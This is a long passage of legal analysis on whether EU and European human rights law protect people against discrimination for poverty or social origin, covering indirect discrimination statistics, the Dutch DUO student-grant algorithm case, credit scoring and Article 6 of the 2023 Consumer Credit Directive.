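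The second case concerned judges' pay. Most Romanian judges had sued for higher pay between 2006 and 2009, and they received back payments until 2015. Judges who joined after 1 January 2010 received none, although they did the same work. The Romanian court asked whether other provisions of EU law could supplement the directive's list of grounds but, as Meenan notes, did not specify which provisions. In *Curtea de Apel Alba Iulia and Others* (2022), the Court of Justice confirmed again that the list is exhaustive.

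*Zetschek* (a fictitious name), decided in October 2024, concerned a German federal judge who wanted to postpone his retirement. German law allowed this for federal civil servants but not for federal judges, and some federal states allowed it for their own judges. The administrative court in Karlsruhe asked whether the difference in treatment was direct age discrimination, and the Court of Justice said that it was not. The official notice of the judgment, *HB/Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2024), describes the difference as one of socio-professional category or place of work. HSI, a German labour law institute, likewise reports that the rule involved no unequal treatment based directly on age.

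A letting agency that accepts teachers and rejects cleaners with the same income and savings is distinguishing by occupation, as the rules in these cases did. The situations are legally close, although none of these claimants was poor and a rule about when judges retire raises different moral questions from one that screens out cleaners. Marta could not challenge the agency's distinction under the directives unless it put women, or people of a particular ethnic origin, at a disadvantage.

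### The Charter's longer list

Marta could reply that Article 21 of the Charter already prohibits discrimination based on social origin, property and birth. The article also covers "any ground such as" those it names, so a court could reasonably read it to include income. And because the Charter has the same legal force as the Treaties, she might ask why a directive's shorter list should prevail.

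In his Opinion in *Kaltoft* (C-354/13), Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen accepted that the wording of Article 21, taken on its own, could support a general principle covering grounds that the article does not name. He rejected the argument for such a principle because the Charter limits its own scope.

Article 51 sets those limits. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law (Article 51(1)), and it cannot give the EU new powers (Article 51(2)). The case note *Case C-354/13 Kaltoft v Municipality of Billund* links the Court's brief treatment of the Charter to its earlier judgment in *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), which concerned a Swedish fisherman prosecuted for tax offences. He could rely on the Charter because part of the unpaid tax was value added tax, which EU law governs, whereas Kaltoft's case had no such connection to EU law.

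The Charter prohibits discrimination because of property, but only where EU law governs the dispute. EU equality law does not govern a claim based on poverty alone, because it covers only six grounds and property is not one of them. To rely on the Charter, the claimant must find another EU rule that applies to her case.

Disputes with private companies raise a further difficulty because Article 51 does not mention private parties. The Court has nevertheless applied Article 21 in disputes between them. In *Egenberger* (2018), a woman who belonged to no church applied for a job with a Protestant welfare organisation in Germany that wanted a church member. The Court held that, in an area that EU law covers, the Charter's ban on religious discrimination was enough in itself to give her rights against a private employer. A German court would have to set aside any conflicting national rule.

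The Court has not said the same about social origin or property. It might, since Article 21 bans discrimination on all its grounds in the same sentence. But *Egenberger* depended on the Employment Equality Directive, which brought religious discrimination at work within EU law. No equality directive does that for social origin, so extending *Egenberger* to it would not be enough to help Marta against the cleaning company.

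### When the Charter does apply

The EU's institutions must always comply with Article 21. The Court could annul a directive that discriminated on the basis of property without justification. The rules for EU staff repeat the Charter's list, so the Commission may not reject an applicant for an official's post because of her social origin. Marta therefore has more protection from class prejudice when applying for a job at the Commission than for a cleaning job at a private company.

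National authorities must comply with Article 21 when they implement EU law, including laws unrelated to equality. In *Léger* (2015), a French doctor refused a blood donation from a man who had had sex with another man, because French rules permanently excluded such donors. No equality directive covers sexual orientation in healthcare, but the French rules implemented an EU directive on blood safety, so the Court tested them against Article 21. It told the French court to check whether better blood tests or more precise questions could protect patients without excluding every man in this group.

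The same approach could work for social origin. Suppose a job centre distributes training places under an EU funding programme, and its software gives lower priority to applicants whose parents lived in social housing. The job centre is probably implementing EU law, so an applicant could rely on Article 21 of the Charter and ask the job centre to justify the criterion. Article 52 would require the limit on her rights to have a basis in law and be a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. If a private college used the same software to select fee-paying students, she would need another EU rule that covered the college's decision.

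There are few judgments on what these Charter grounds mean. One that touches on property is *YS v NK* (2020), brought by a pensioner with a large occupational pension. His former employer, a company 51% owned by the state, had paid the pension since 2010. From 2015, a new Austrian law required the company to withhold part of pensions above certain thresholds and stop increasing them in line with an index. As Meenan explains, the Court found that the Charter's articles on property, equality and non-discrimination did not prevent Austria from passing such a law. A pension contract gives the employee a property interest, but no right to a particular amount.

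The Charter applied in *YS v NK* even though property is not a ground in the directives, probably because the Austrian law affected pay and raised questions of sex and age discrimination, which had already brought the case within EU law. Kaltoft, by contrast, had complained about obesity itself, which is also not a listed ground. A claimant relying on property may therefore do better if she also has a plausible claim on a listed ground. *YS v NK* also shows that wealthy people can invoke property as a ground. A court that took the ground seriously would have to decide whether taxes and benefit rules that favour poorer people need the same justification as rules that harm them.

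### The open list in the European Convention

The list in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights ends with "other status", so the European Court of Human Rights can consider characteristics the list does not name. The Court can therefore move more quickly to whether the state had a good reason for treating people differently.

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as respect for the home or the protection of possessions. A claimant does not have to prove that the state violated one of those rights, but her complaint must fall within the scope of one of them.

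In *Chassagnou v France* (1999), the right to property provided that link. French law made owners of small plots in some areas let a local association hunt on their land, while owners of larger estates could opt out. Several small landowners objected to hunting. The Strasbourg court found that the law discriminated against them on grounds of property, because only larger landowners could use their land according to their conscience.

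The same Convention right can cover social benefits. In *Stec v United Kingdom* (2005), the Strasbourg court accepted that a benefit counts as a possession if national law gives people a right to it, even if they have not paid contributions. A claimant can therefore challenge a discriminatory benefit rule under Article 14. Marta's loan and flat are harder cases. The Convention contains no right to borrow money, and the right to respect for one's home does not generally include a right to be given one.

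Even where Article 14 applies, the Strasbourg court usually leaves governments wide discretion over economic and social policy. It demands much stronger reasons for differences in treatment based on race or sex. An open list makes it easier for a poor claimant to bring a case, but does not guarantee that judges will examine the treatment strictly.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that states must follow the general principles of interpretation that the Strasbourg court sets out, even in cases against other states. The Charter's official explanations also link Article 21 to Article 14 where the two overlap, so the Strasbourg court's interpretation of "property" could influence the Court of Justice.

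Protocol 12 to the Convention, in force since 2005, does not require a link to another Convention right. It prohibits discrimination on the same grounds as Article 14, both in the enjoyment of "any right set forth by law" and by any public authority. A person whom a city office treats worse because of her social origin could rely on it, but only in a state that has ratified it. Spain, the Netherlands and Romania have done so, while France and Germany had not by 2024. Like the Convention itself, the Protocol is aimed mainly at states, so it gives Marta no direct claim against her bank.

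### The 2026 recommendation on equality and AI

On 4 March 2026 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of its member states, applied this broader approach to artificial intelligence in *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence*. The recommendation covers private companies as well as public bodies. Its list of grounds of discrimination includes social origin, property and birth. The list does not name income or education, but it is open-ended.

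The recommendation also covers discrimination by proxy, which has wider consequences under this longer list than under the EU directives. Suppose a lender lowers Marta's score because of her postcode. Under the directives, she would have to connect the postcode with a ground such as ethnic origin. If property is a protected characteristic, as the recommendation's list suggests, she could complain that the postcode is a proxy for wealth. The lender might still justify using it, for example by showing that it predicts repayment and that less harmful data would not suffice.

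Several measures the Council of Europe recommends would help her discover the problem. It says governments should require companies that supply or use AI systems to document them and to explain to the people affected what role the systems play in decisions. Governments should also consider giving equality bodies the right to obtain information about these systems and test them. The preamble warns that an AI system may comply with all AI-specific legislation and still be used in a way that discriminates.

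All EU member states belong to the Council of Europe, so the recommendation is addressed to all of them. It is not binding, and the Committee asks governments to act in line with their existing obligations under Article 14 and, where they have ratified it, Protocol 12. A government could follow the recommendation by adding social origin and property to its equality law, but Marta cannot sue a bank for ignoring it. The Committee also asks governments to review their progress regularly and report back, but sets no deadline for either.

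## When treating poor people worse is indirect discrimination on a protected ground

A rule that disadvantages poor people breaches the EU equality directives if it also puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the business cannot justify it. In much of Europe, women and some ethnic minorities are more likely to be poor, so poor claimants can sometimes win even though poverty is not on the directives' closed list of protected grounds. But a claimant has to prove facts about other people that she rarely knows, such as how many applicants of each ethnic origin the rule excluded.

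Article 2(2)(b) of the Racial Equality Directive sets out the test for indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin, and the other directives use very similar wording. The claimant identifies a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" and shows that one group does worse under it than another. The burden of proof then moves to the business, which can still justify the rule.

### An income threshold for flats

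Suppose a large letting company rejects everyone who earns less than €2,000 a month. In one year 10,000 people apply, 2,000 of them from an ethnic minority.

| Group | Applicants | Refused | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 80% |
| All applicants | 10,000 | 2,600 | 7,400 | 74% |

The neutral criterion is the threshold. In an indirect discrimination claim, the court looks at how the threshold affects each group as a whole. The company might reply that it treats a minority applicant on €1,800 exactly like anyone else on €1,800, but that would be a good answer only to a claim of direct discrimination. If the court compared only people with equal incomes, it would never find that an income rule disadvantages a group. The company can still argue that income matters, but only when justifying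 the rule.

The choice of comparison group can decide the case. If the company advertises its threshold, many people on low incomes will not apply. Suppose 90% of those below €2,000 stay away in both groups. The company then refuses only 100 of 1,100 minority applicants and 160 of 6,560 others, so the acceptance rates are 91% and 98%. Its records leave out most of the people the rule excludes. The directive's test is whether a rule "would put" a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant can use income statistics for the local population instead.

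EU law sets no fixed threshold for how large the difference in acceptance rates must be. In 1978, US agencies published a rule of thumb for hiring that treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In the original figures, the minority's acceptance rate is 0.625 times that of everyone else (50% divided by 80%), so the letting company would clearly fail that test.

The Court of Justice considered a much smaller gap in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). British employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89. The Court doubted that these figures alone showed discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap sufficient but accepted the government's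 justification.

Small numbers weaken the evidence. If only four people from the minority had applied and the company had refused two, their refusal rate would still be 50%. But even if each had only a 20% risk of refusal, chance alone would produce at least two refusals about 18% of the time.

### Electricity meters, a car loan and Danish housing estates

Three judgments of the Court of Justice show how closely a claimant must tie a neutral criterion to ethnic origin.

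The facts of *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) resemble scoring by postcode. CHEZ, an electricity supplier, fixed the meters in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, about 6 metres above the ground. Meters in other areas were usually at 1.7 metres, according to Law & Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015). CHEZ said people had tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who was not Roma, ran a grocer's shop in the district. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which supported her case, says she complained to Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission after receiving a large bill that she could not check against her meter.

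The Court held that CHEZ had discriminated directly if it had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. It left that question to the court in Sofia but pointed to evidence of such reasons. CHEZ had raised the meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and it had said in other proceedings that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering. If the Sofia court found no such reasons, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. The Court said the disadvantage need not be serious or obvious, as long as the practice particularly affects people of a given ethnic origin.

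A letting company that marks down applicants from a postcode because its staff distrust the Roma who live there would discriminate directly, and it would have almost no defence. The case is harder to classify if a model has learned from old rent arrears that the postcode predicts missed payments, because nobody at the company may have considered ethnic origin. The European Commission acknowledges in its July 2026 report that it can be difficult to say whether an algorithm discriminates directly or indirectly.

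*Jyske Finans* (2017) limited what counts as indirect discrimination. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and his partner applied to Jyske Finans for a loan to buy a used car. Both sent copies of their driving licences. The lender also asked Huskic for his passport or residence permit, because his licence showed that he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The lender said it was following anti-money-laundering rules.

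The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. Country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, since people of many origins are born in the same country. For indirect discrimination, the Court required a specific comparison showing that the practice disadvantaged people of a particular ethnic origin. A general argument that a rule about foreign birthplaces affects people of foreign origin more than others was not enough.

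If the letting company's 2,000 minority applicants share an ethnic origin, *Jyske Finans* is no obstacle to their claim. But a claimant whose only statistics compare people born in the country with people born abroad would have trouble, because those figures do not identify an ethnic group.

The Court took a more generous view in *Slagelse*, decided on 18 December 2025. Danish law identifies troubled public housing estates by measures of employment, education, income and crime. According to the Court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), such an estate becomes a "transformation area" if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half its residents for five years. The landlord must then reduce the share of public family housing, for example by selling or demolishing flats, and tenants may lose their homes. Landlords of equally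 poor estates with fewer such residents do not face the same obligation.

The European Commission reports that, according to the Court, a criterion may be based on ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups, since otherwise a state could escape the directive by treating all of them badly. Denmark therefore could not defend its category solely by arguing that it covered people from most of the world and so described no ethnic group. The Court also held that nationality and country of birth can count as evidence of ethnic origin in combination with other factors. The Danish definition combined a person's own nationality and birthplace with those of the parents, whereas Jyske Finans had considered only where its customer was born.

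The Court left it to the national court to decide whether Denmark had discriminated, as Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark* reports. In February 2025, the Court's Advocate General had concluded that there was direct discrimination, according to The Brussels Times' *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules* (2025).

The Danish law in *Slagelse* treated equally poor estates differently according to who lived there, so the tenants could argue that the reason was ethnic origin. If Denmark had selected estates only by income and unemployment, the tenants would have needed statistics showing that the rule disadvantaged particular ethnic groups more than others, and the government could have defended it as a measure against poverty.

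### Shifting the burden of proof

The letting company's minority applicants have an unusually strong case because they know the threshold and have figures for both groups. A court could presume indirect discrimination from the gap between 50% and 80%, and the company would then have to rebut the presumption or justify the rule. It could dispute the figures, for example by showing that the claimant had counted some people twice.

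In *Danfoss* (1989), an equal pay case from Denmark, employees could not tell how the company calculated their individual supplements. Women earned 6.85% less than men on average. The Court held that if a pay system is completely opaque, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once a woman shows a difference in average pay across a fairly large number of employees. She does not have to identify which supplement caused it. By analogy, a person disadvantaged by a secret score could challenge the whole scoring system, but she would still need figures on its results.

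Getting those figures is often the hardest part. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for the same job at a German company and was not interviewed either time. She asked to see the file of whoever was hired. In *Meister* (2012), the Court said that EU equality law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. In *CHEZ*, the Court similarly treated it as relevant that the company had called tampering in the district common knowledge but had produced no evidence of it.

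National courts do not always apply these rules well. In the Commission's 2026 report, 14 member states and about eight of the 11 equality bodies that replied reported significant obstacles in shifting the burden of proof, mainly because courts and lawyers did not understand the rule. Only two member states had done anything to address the problem.

According to the Commission, 16 member states accept situation testing as evidence. Two testers who differ only in ethnic origin, for example, apply for the same flat, and a difference in the replies suggests discrimination. The method works well for direct discrimination, but it would not reveal the letting company's income threshold, because the company would refuse both testers if each earned €1,800. To uncover an income rule, the testers would need different incomes, and the claimant would then need population statistics to link income to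 ethnic origin.

### Justifying the rule

A letting company has a legitimate reason to avoid tenants who will not pay. To pass the test, it must also show that the threshold serves this aim and that no less harmful rule would do so equally well.

Whether the threshold is suitable depends on evidence. If tenants just below €2,000 have fallen into arrears no more often than those just above it, the figure is arbitrary. A single threshold is also hard to defend if the flats differ in price, since someone on €1,900 may struggle to pay a rent of €1,200 but manage €600.

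The next question is whether the company needs this rule. Suppose it could compare each applicant's income with the rent of the flat they want, and accept proof of two years of paying rent on time from people who narrowly fail. Its records suggest that arrears would not rise. The company would refuse 760 minority applicants (38%) and 1,760 others (22%). The ratio of the minority acceptance rate to that of other applicants would rise from 0.625 to 0.79, so a court could well find the fixed threshold unnecessary.

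The alternative does little for poor applicants overall. Total refusals fall only from 2,600 to 2,520, and refusals of people outside the minority rise by 160. A company can thus reduce its legal risk by spreading refusals more evenly between ethnic groups, while still refusing almost as many people on low incomes.

*CHEZ* shows how a court can test a company's reasons. The Court accepted that preventing tampering and recording consumption properly were legitimate aims, but CHEZ had to prove that there was a problem in the district and that it continued. The Sofia court also had to check whether there were less harmful ways to protect the meters. In a blog post for EU Law Analysis (2015), Simon Cox of the Open Society Justice Initiative, which backed Nikolova, cites a rival supplier, EVN, which had put meters at normal height in a mainly Roma district elsewhere in Bulgaria. EVN said that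 customers there paid 95% of their charges. A payment rate does not measure tampering directly, but a court could reasonably ask CHEZ why it could not put its meters at normal height too.

A rule can be disproportionate even if no alternative works as well. The summary of the judgment by the European Court of Justice (2015) says that the practice seemed disproportionate even if people had abused the meters. The practice affected every household in the district, including those that had always paid, stopped them from checking their consumption and marked them all as suspects. A score that penalises a whole postcode has a similar defect, because a tenant with a perfect payment record can escape it only by moving.

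An individual income check is easier to defend because it looks at the applicant's own finances, which clearly affect whether they can pay the rent. Many claims against carefully chosen income rules will therefore fail at this stage, even if the difference between ethnic groups is large.

### The 1,600 refused applicants outside the minority

Of the 2,600 people below the threshold, 1,600 (62%) do not belong to the minority but lost the same flats under this rule. Could they sue as Nikolova did?

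The Court said in *CHEZ* that the ban on ethnic discrimination also protects people who are not of the ethnic origin in question but suffer the same disadvantage from a collective measure. The European Commission adds that a victim needs no close relationship with the group, although a few member states may still require one. Read literally, the judgment could cover the 1,600, because if the threshold puts the minority at a particular disadvantage, everyone else it excludes suffers that disadvantage too.

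That reading faces a strong objection. Cox explains Nikolova's disadvantage by comparing her with electricity users in non-Roma districts. She was worse off because CHEZ had treated her district as a Roma district. But the 1,600 are worse off than people with higher incomes, and the company would have refused them even if nobody from a minority had applied. If they could all sue, then any rule that indirectly disadvantaged one ethnic group would give a claim to everyone it affected, and the directive would come close to protecting poverty itself. The Court has not ruled on this point, but a national court would probably be reluctant to extend the directive that far.

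A postcode rule would be closer to Nikolova's case. If the company rejected everyone from a mainly Roma district, a non-Roma resident would be in much the same position as Nikolova, whatever the resident's income.

Some of the 1,600 could instead rely on sex, which EU law also protects in housing. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants are women, and the company refuses 1,550 women (31%) and 1,050 men (21%). The acceptance rates are 69% and 79%, a ratio of 0.87. That is close to the figure in *Seymour-Smith*, so the women have an arguable case, but it could fail. If 950 of the 1,600 are women, including Marta, the other 650, a quarter of everyone refused, are men with no listed ground of their own. Some may be disabled or over 60, but the directives do not cover disability or age in housing.

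Under *Parris* (2016), the Irish pension case, a claimant who cannot show discrimination on either of two grounds alone cannot succeed by combining them. For example, a scoring rule might be applied to 2,000 applicants, with 500 each of minority women, minority men, other women and other men. It refuses 250 minority women and 250 other men, but only 100 minority men and 100 other women. The refusal rate is then 35% for women and for men, and 35% for minority and non-minority applicants. A court that follows *Parris* would find no discrimination, although the rule refuses 50% of minority women and only 20% of other women. Real figures will seldom balance this exactly, but a disadvantage concentrated in a small subgroup can easily look minor in the totals.

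In *Bervidi*, decided in September 2025, an employee asked for changed working hours so that she could care for her severely disabled child. Her employer would agree only to a provisional arrangement and pointed out that she was not disabled herself. The Court held that the ban on indirect disability discrimination can protect a worker because of her association with a disabled person, and that she may be entitled to reasonable accommodation. A cleaning company that marks down applicants for years of low, part-time earnings might therefore have to justify this to a mother who had worked short hours to look after a disabled son. This protection applies only at work, so the Employment Equality Directive would not stop the letting company from using the same criterion against her.

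### Dutch student grants

Member states mentioned only one court judgment on algorithmic discrimination to the Commission for its 2026 report, a decision by the Dutch District Court of Overijssel on 29 October 2024 (ECLI:NL:RBOVE:2024:5627). The case concerned DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and DUO used a risk score to decide whose address to check.

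According to Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024), the score used the student's age, the distance to the parents' home and the type of education, none of which directly recorded ethnic origin. DUO multiplied the risk by 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, by 1.1 for the next two, by 1 for higher professional education and by 0.8 for university. DUO staff then chose students for unannounced home visits, concentrating on those with high scores.

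Education is part of socio-economic status, and the Dutch system sorts children into tracks at about age 12. The Dutch government said in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that using a person's type of education as a criterion could cause indirect discrimination, because unequal opportunities leave some groups over-represented on certain courses. It accepted the criterion where education was relevant to the decision, such as hiring for a job that requires a qualification, but called for great restraint in using it to predict risk.

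The education minister reported in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Studiefinanciering*, 2024) that DUO's automated score had classed students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff had then selected them for home visits six times as often. Researchers found no sign that individual officials had done this deliberately. Some of the bias may have come from the instructions, which excluded student residences from the visits.

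The justification failed because age and level of education did not predict abuse well enough, and distance had some predictive value only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. Researchers found this by examining random checks from 2014 and 2017. DUO had neither based the selection process on validated research nor evaluated it carefully afterwards.

The student in the Overijssel case had appealed against DUO's decision. According to the minister's letter, the court held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because indirect discrimination had affected how it selected students for checks. The court excluded the evidence and, since DUO had no other, annulled the decision. It did not have to decide whether the student lived away from home.

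The minister expected other courts to rule the same way and decided to reverse every penalty and repayment demand resulting from the old selection process between 2012 and June 2023. He estimated that this would affect 10,000 students and cost more than €47 million. The reversal covered students of every ethnic origin, including some who had cheated. Vocational students of Dutch origin therefore benefited from a finding about ethnic discrimination. The letting company's 1,600 might benefit in the same way if the company abandoned its threshold after losing a case to a minority applicant.

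Amnesty International argues that DUO also discriminated on grounds of socio-economic status, but the minister's legal reasoning did not depend on that claim. If students of Dutch and non-European origin had been spread evenly across types of education and neighbourhoods, DUO's weak predictions would have been just as unfair to vocational students, but there would have been no such evidence of ethnic discrimination.

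### Why so few claims succeed

Sometimes poverty and a protected ground do not overlap enough to support a claim. Suppose the letting company's threshold again excluded 2,600 poor people, but this time they were 560 of the 2,000 minority applicants (28%) and 2,040 of the 8,000 others (25.5%). The acceptance rates would be 72% and 74.5%, a ratio of 0.97, and almost certainly none of the people excluded could prove indirect ethnic discrimination.

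Elsewhere the overlap exists but nobody can measure it, because landlords and banks seldom record their customers' ethnic origin and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The consultancy PwC faced the same problem in the first Dutch investigation, and could show only that DUO probably checked students more often in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background. When the national statistics office later supplied data on the students' own backgrounds, the disparity appeared even larger. A private claimant has no comparable way to obtain such data. The European Commission plans a recommendation on equality data, and says that member states must give victims easy access to relevant statistics.

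Some applicants never learn which criterion excluded them, and many other victims do not report discrimination. Surveys by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which the Commission cites, suggest that only 5% to 11% of victims report discrimination of any kind, and that the main reason others do not is that they believe reporting would change nothing.

This helps explain why there are so few cases. Of the 27 member states, only the Netherlands told the Commission about cases that a court or equality body had handled. It named the Overijssel judgment and an equality body's preliminary inquiry into the office that pays childcare benefits. The count may miss cases because it relies on governments' own answers, but most governments also said they had almost no experience of testing algorithms for bias. Only Austria has rules that make algorithmic discrimination easier for victims to prove.

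Equality bodies could take over some of this work, but almost none of those surveyed felt equipped to assess an automated system. Finland's was the notable exception. The EU AI Act will let designated bodies request documents about high-risk AI systems and, if those are insufficient, ask the authorities to arrange technical tests. By July 2026, 21 member states had given this role to at least one equality body, but the arrangements were not yet operating. The obligations for most high-risk uses begin only in December 2027.

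Collective claims would also suit these cases, since one rule may affect thousands of people who each lose too little to sue. The directives do not require member states to allow such claims. Twenty states allow them in some form, but the Commission describes collective redress as one of the least used ways of enforcing equality law. It also found that sanctions are often close to the legal minimum, while litigation is expensive. A refused tenant might spend years in court and recover less than her costs, so a company whose threshold may be unlawful has little reason to expect a challenge.

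## Credit scoring and lending

EU secondary law comes closest to protecting socio-economic status in consumer lending. Since 20 November 2026, a directive on consumer credit has required member states to ensure that lenders' conditions for granting a loan do not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, which includes property and social origin. But the directive also makes lenders check income and lets them set different conditions for objective reasons. A bank may therefore still refuse a loan to an applicant who cannot afford the repayments, but it would have more trouble defending a refusal based on the applicant's district or mother's job.

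### From a score to an interest rate

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to default on a loan. The lender treats the default rate among past borrowers with the same score as the applicant's own risk. On a scale where every 20 points double the odds of repayment, about 42 points separate a borrower with a 2% risk from one with an 8% risk.

The risk determines the lowest interest rate at which the lender does not lose money. For a one-year loan repaid in a single sum, the break-even rate satisfies this equation:

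(1−p)(1+r) + p(1−L) = 1+f

Here p is the probability of default, r the interest rate, L the share of the loan that the lender loses on a default, and f the rate the lender pays to borrow. The left side is what the lender expects to get back for each euro it lends, and the right side is what it owes. Solving for the interest rate gives r = (f + pL)/(1−p). If L is 60% and f is 3%, the lender must charge about 4.3% to a borrower with a 2% probability of default and about 8.5% to a borrower with an 8% probability.

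Suppose a bank lends €3,000 each to 100 people who each have an 8% risk of default. At the end of the year, the bank owes €309,000. Eight borrowers default and pay back only €1,200 each, so the other 92 must pay €3,254 each to cover the rest. If the bank had put those 92 in the group with a 2% risk, they would have paid €3,129 each. Each of them repaid in full but paid about €126 more because of the group the bank put them in.

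Actual rates are higher because lenders also have to cover their running costs and make a profit. If processing an application costs €60, that adds about 2 percentage points to the rate on a €3,000 loan but about 20 points on a €300 loan. People who borrow small sums can therefore face high rates even if they are very likely to repay.

Lenders refuse applicants whose risk of default is too high. Many member states cap interest rates, and if the cap is 15%, the bank in this example loses money on anyone whose risk is above 16%. If 100 people with a 20% risk apply, the bank rejects them all, although 80 would repay. A cap protects borrowers from very expensive loans but also leaves some people unable to borrow legally.

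The equation treats the risk as fixed, although a higher rate can push someone with a tight budget into default. It also assumes that the bank's estimate is right. If Marta's own risk is 2% but the bank gives her the 8% average for her district, she pays the extra €126 to cover her neighbours' defaults. A competing bank could profitably offer her a lower rate, but only if it had better information about her.

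### Income and signs of class

Income is direct evidence of whether someone can repay a loan. Suppose Marta takes home €1,300 a month and spends €1,150 on rent and living costs, which leaves her €150. At 8.5% interest, a €3,000 loan costs about €262 a month over one year or €136 over two. She can afford the two-year loan but not the one-year loan, which the bank could not have worked out from her postcode.

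A lender learns little about a person's budget from their postcode, job title or phone model. These can still predict default because they correlate with things the lender does not see, such as savings, secure work or parents who would help in an emergency. A lender that uses them is therefore partly scoring applicants by their social class.

The best-known European evidence comes from a German online furniture shop. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) studied about 270,000 purchases made there between October 2015 and December 2016, all of which customers could pay for after delivery. It compared a conventional credit bureau score with a few details that any website can record, such as the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase. Customers with Android phones or tablets defaulted on 1.79% of orders, compared with 1.07% for those with Apple's iOS.

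To compare the two methods, the researchers measured how often each ranked a randomly chosen paying customer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The bureau score was right 68.3% of the time, the website details 69.6% and the two together 73.6%. A serious argument for using the website details is that they also worked for customers who had no bureau score, so they could help someone without a credit history get credit. But more than 98% of the Android orders did not end in default, so a shop that turned away Android users would mostly turn away people who pay. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that algorithmic decisions can be unfair even if they harm no protected group, for example when they use seemingly irrelevant criteria or rest on incorrect predictions.

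Human lenders are not necessarily fairer. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) examined a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom, where applications went to stricter or more lenient employees roughly at random. This made it possible to estimate the profit from applicants whom a strict employee would refuse but a lenient one would accept. Judged by long-run profit, employees were biased against immigrants and older people. The lender assessed its employees by a short-term measure, which gave them a reason to avoid applicants who were short of cash but would have been profitable over time. A model trained to predict the same measure would probably learn the same bias, even without data on age or immigration.

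### The Finnish tribunal decision of 2018

In July 2015 a Finnish man tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him because of a statistical score that gave points for sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers, because more people in those groups had defaulted. The man himself had no record of missed payments, and the lender had not examined his income or finances.

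Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on 21 March 2018 (case 216/2017) that refusing a man credit on the basis of statistics about other people was direct discrimination. It found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The statistics may well have been accurate, but that did not justify judging him by other people's payment records. The tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order.

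EU equality law would have supported only part of that decision. Directive 2004/113 covers sex discrimination in lending, and a court might treat mother tongue as evidence of ethnic origin. Age and place of residence counted because the Finnish act has a longer, open-ended list of protected grounds. Of these criteria, residence matters most for poorer applicants, but no EU equality directive would have prohibited its use unless it also disadvantaged a protected group.

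Removing a protected ground from a model does not guarantee equal results either. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The Law of Equal Opportunities or Unintended Consequences?*, tested this on car loans from an EU bank. Sex helped predict default, and removing it changed the proportions of men and women the model would accept. They conclude that a ban on using sex does not necessarily benefit women. A lender that removes postcodes should likewise check how this affects poorer applicants, since the model may give more weight to job titles instead.

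### Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive

The European Parliament and Council's 2023 directive on credit agreements (Directive 2023/2225) replaces a consumer credit directive from 2008. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including loans under €200 and many "buy now, pay later" offers, which the old rules left out. It does not cover mortgages. Those fall under the 2014 Mortgage Credit Directive, which has no equivalent of the 2023 directive's article on discrimination.

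Article 6 requires member states to ensure that the conditions for getting credit do not discriminate against consumers legally resident in the EU. The forbidden grounds are nationality, place of residence and any ground "as referred to in Article 21" of the Charter. The article therefore covers social origin, property and birth. It also covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, which the equality directives protect only at work. If Marta's bank gives her a lower score for being 57, it now needs an objective reason.

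"Property" is ambiguous, but the French and German versions of the Charter use *fortune* and *Vermögen*, which both mean wealth. If a bank rejects an applicant because she has no savings, she can therefore argue that it treated her worse because of property. The argument is less certain for income, which the Charter does not name. A court would have to decide whether Article 6 adopts the Charter's open-ended wording or only its named grounds.

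The second paragraph of Article 6 contains a broad exception that lets lenders offer different conditions of access to credit if "objective criteria" duly justify them. Low income and high existing debts will usually qualify because they directly affect a borrower's ability to repay. The equality directives still apply in full.

How much Article 6 helps poorer borrowers depends on what courts accept as an objective criterion. A lender will argue that a statistical correlation is objective because it can be checked against repayment records. If courts agreed, Article 6 would prohibit little more than refusing profitable borrowers out of prejudice. A stricter court could ask, as courts do in indirect discrimination cases, whether the lender needs the criterion when it already has the applicant's income, expenses and payment history. The words "duly justified" support the stricter reading, but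 the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted them.

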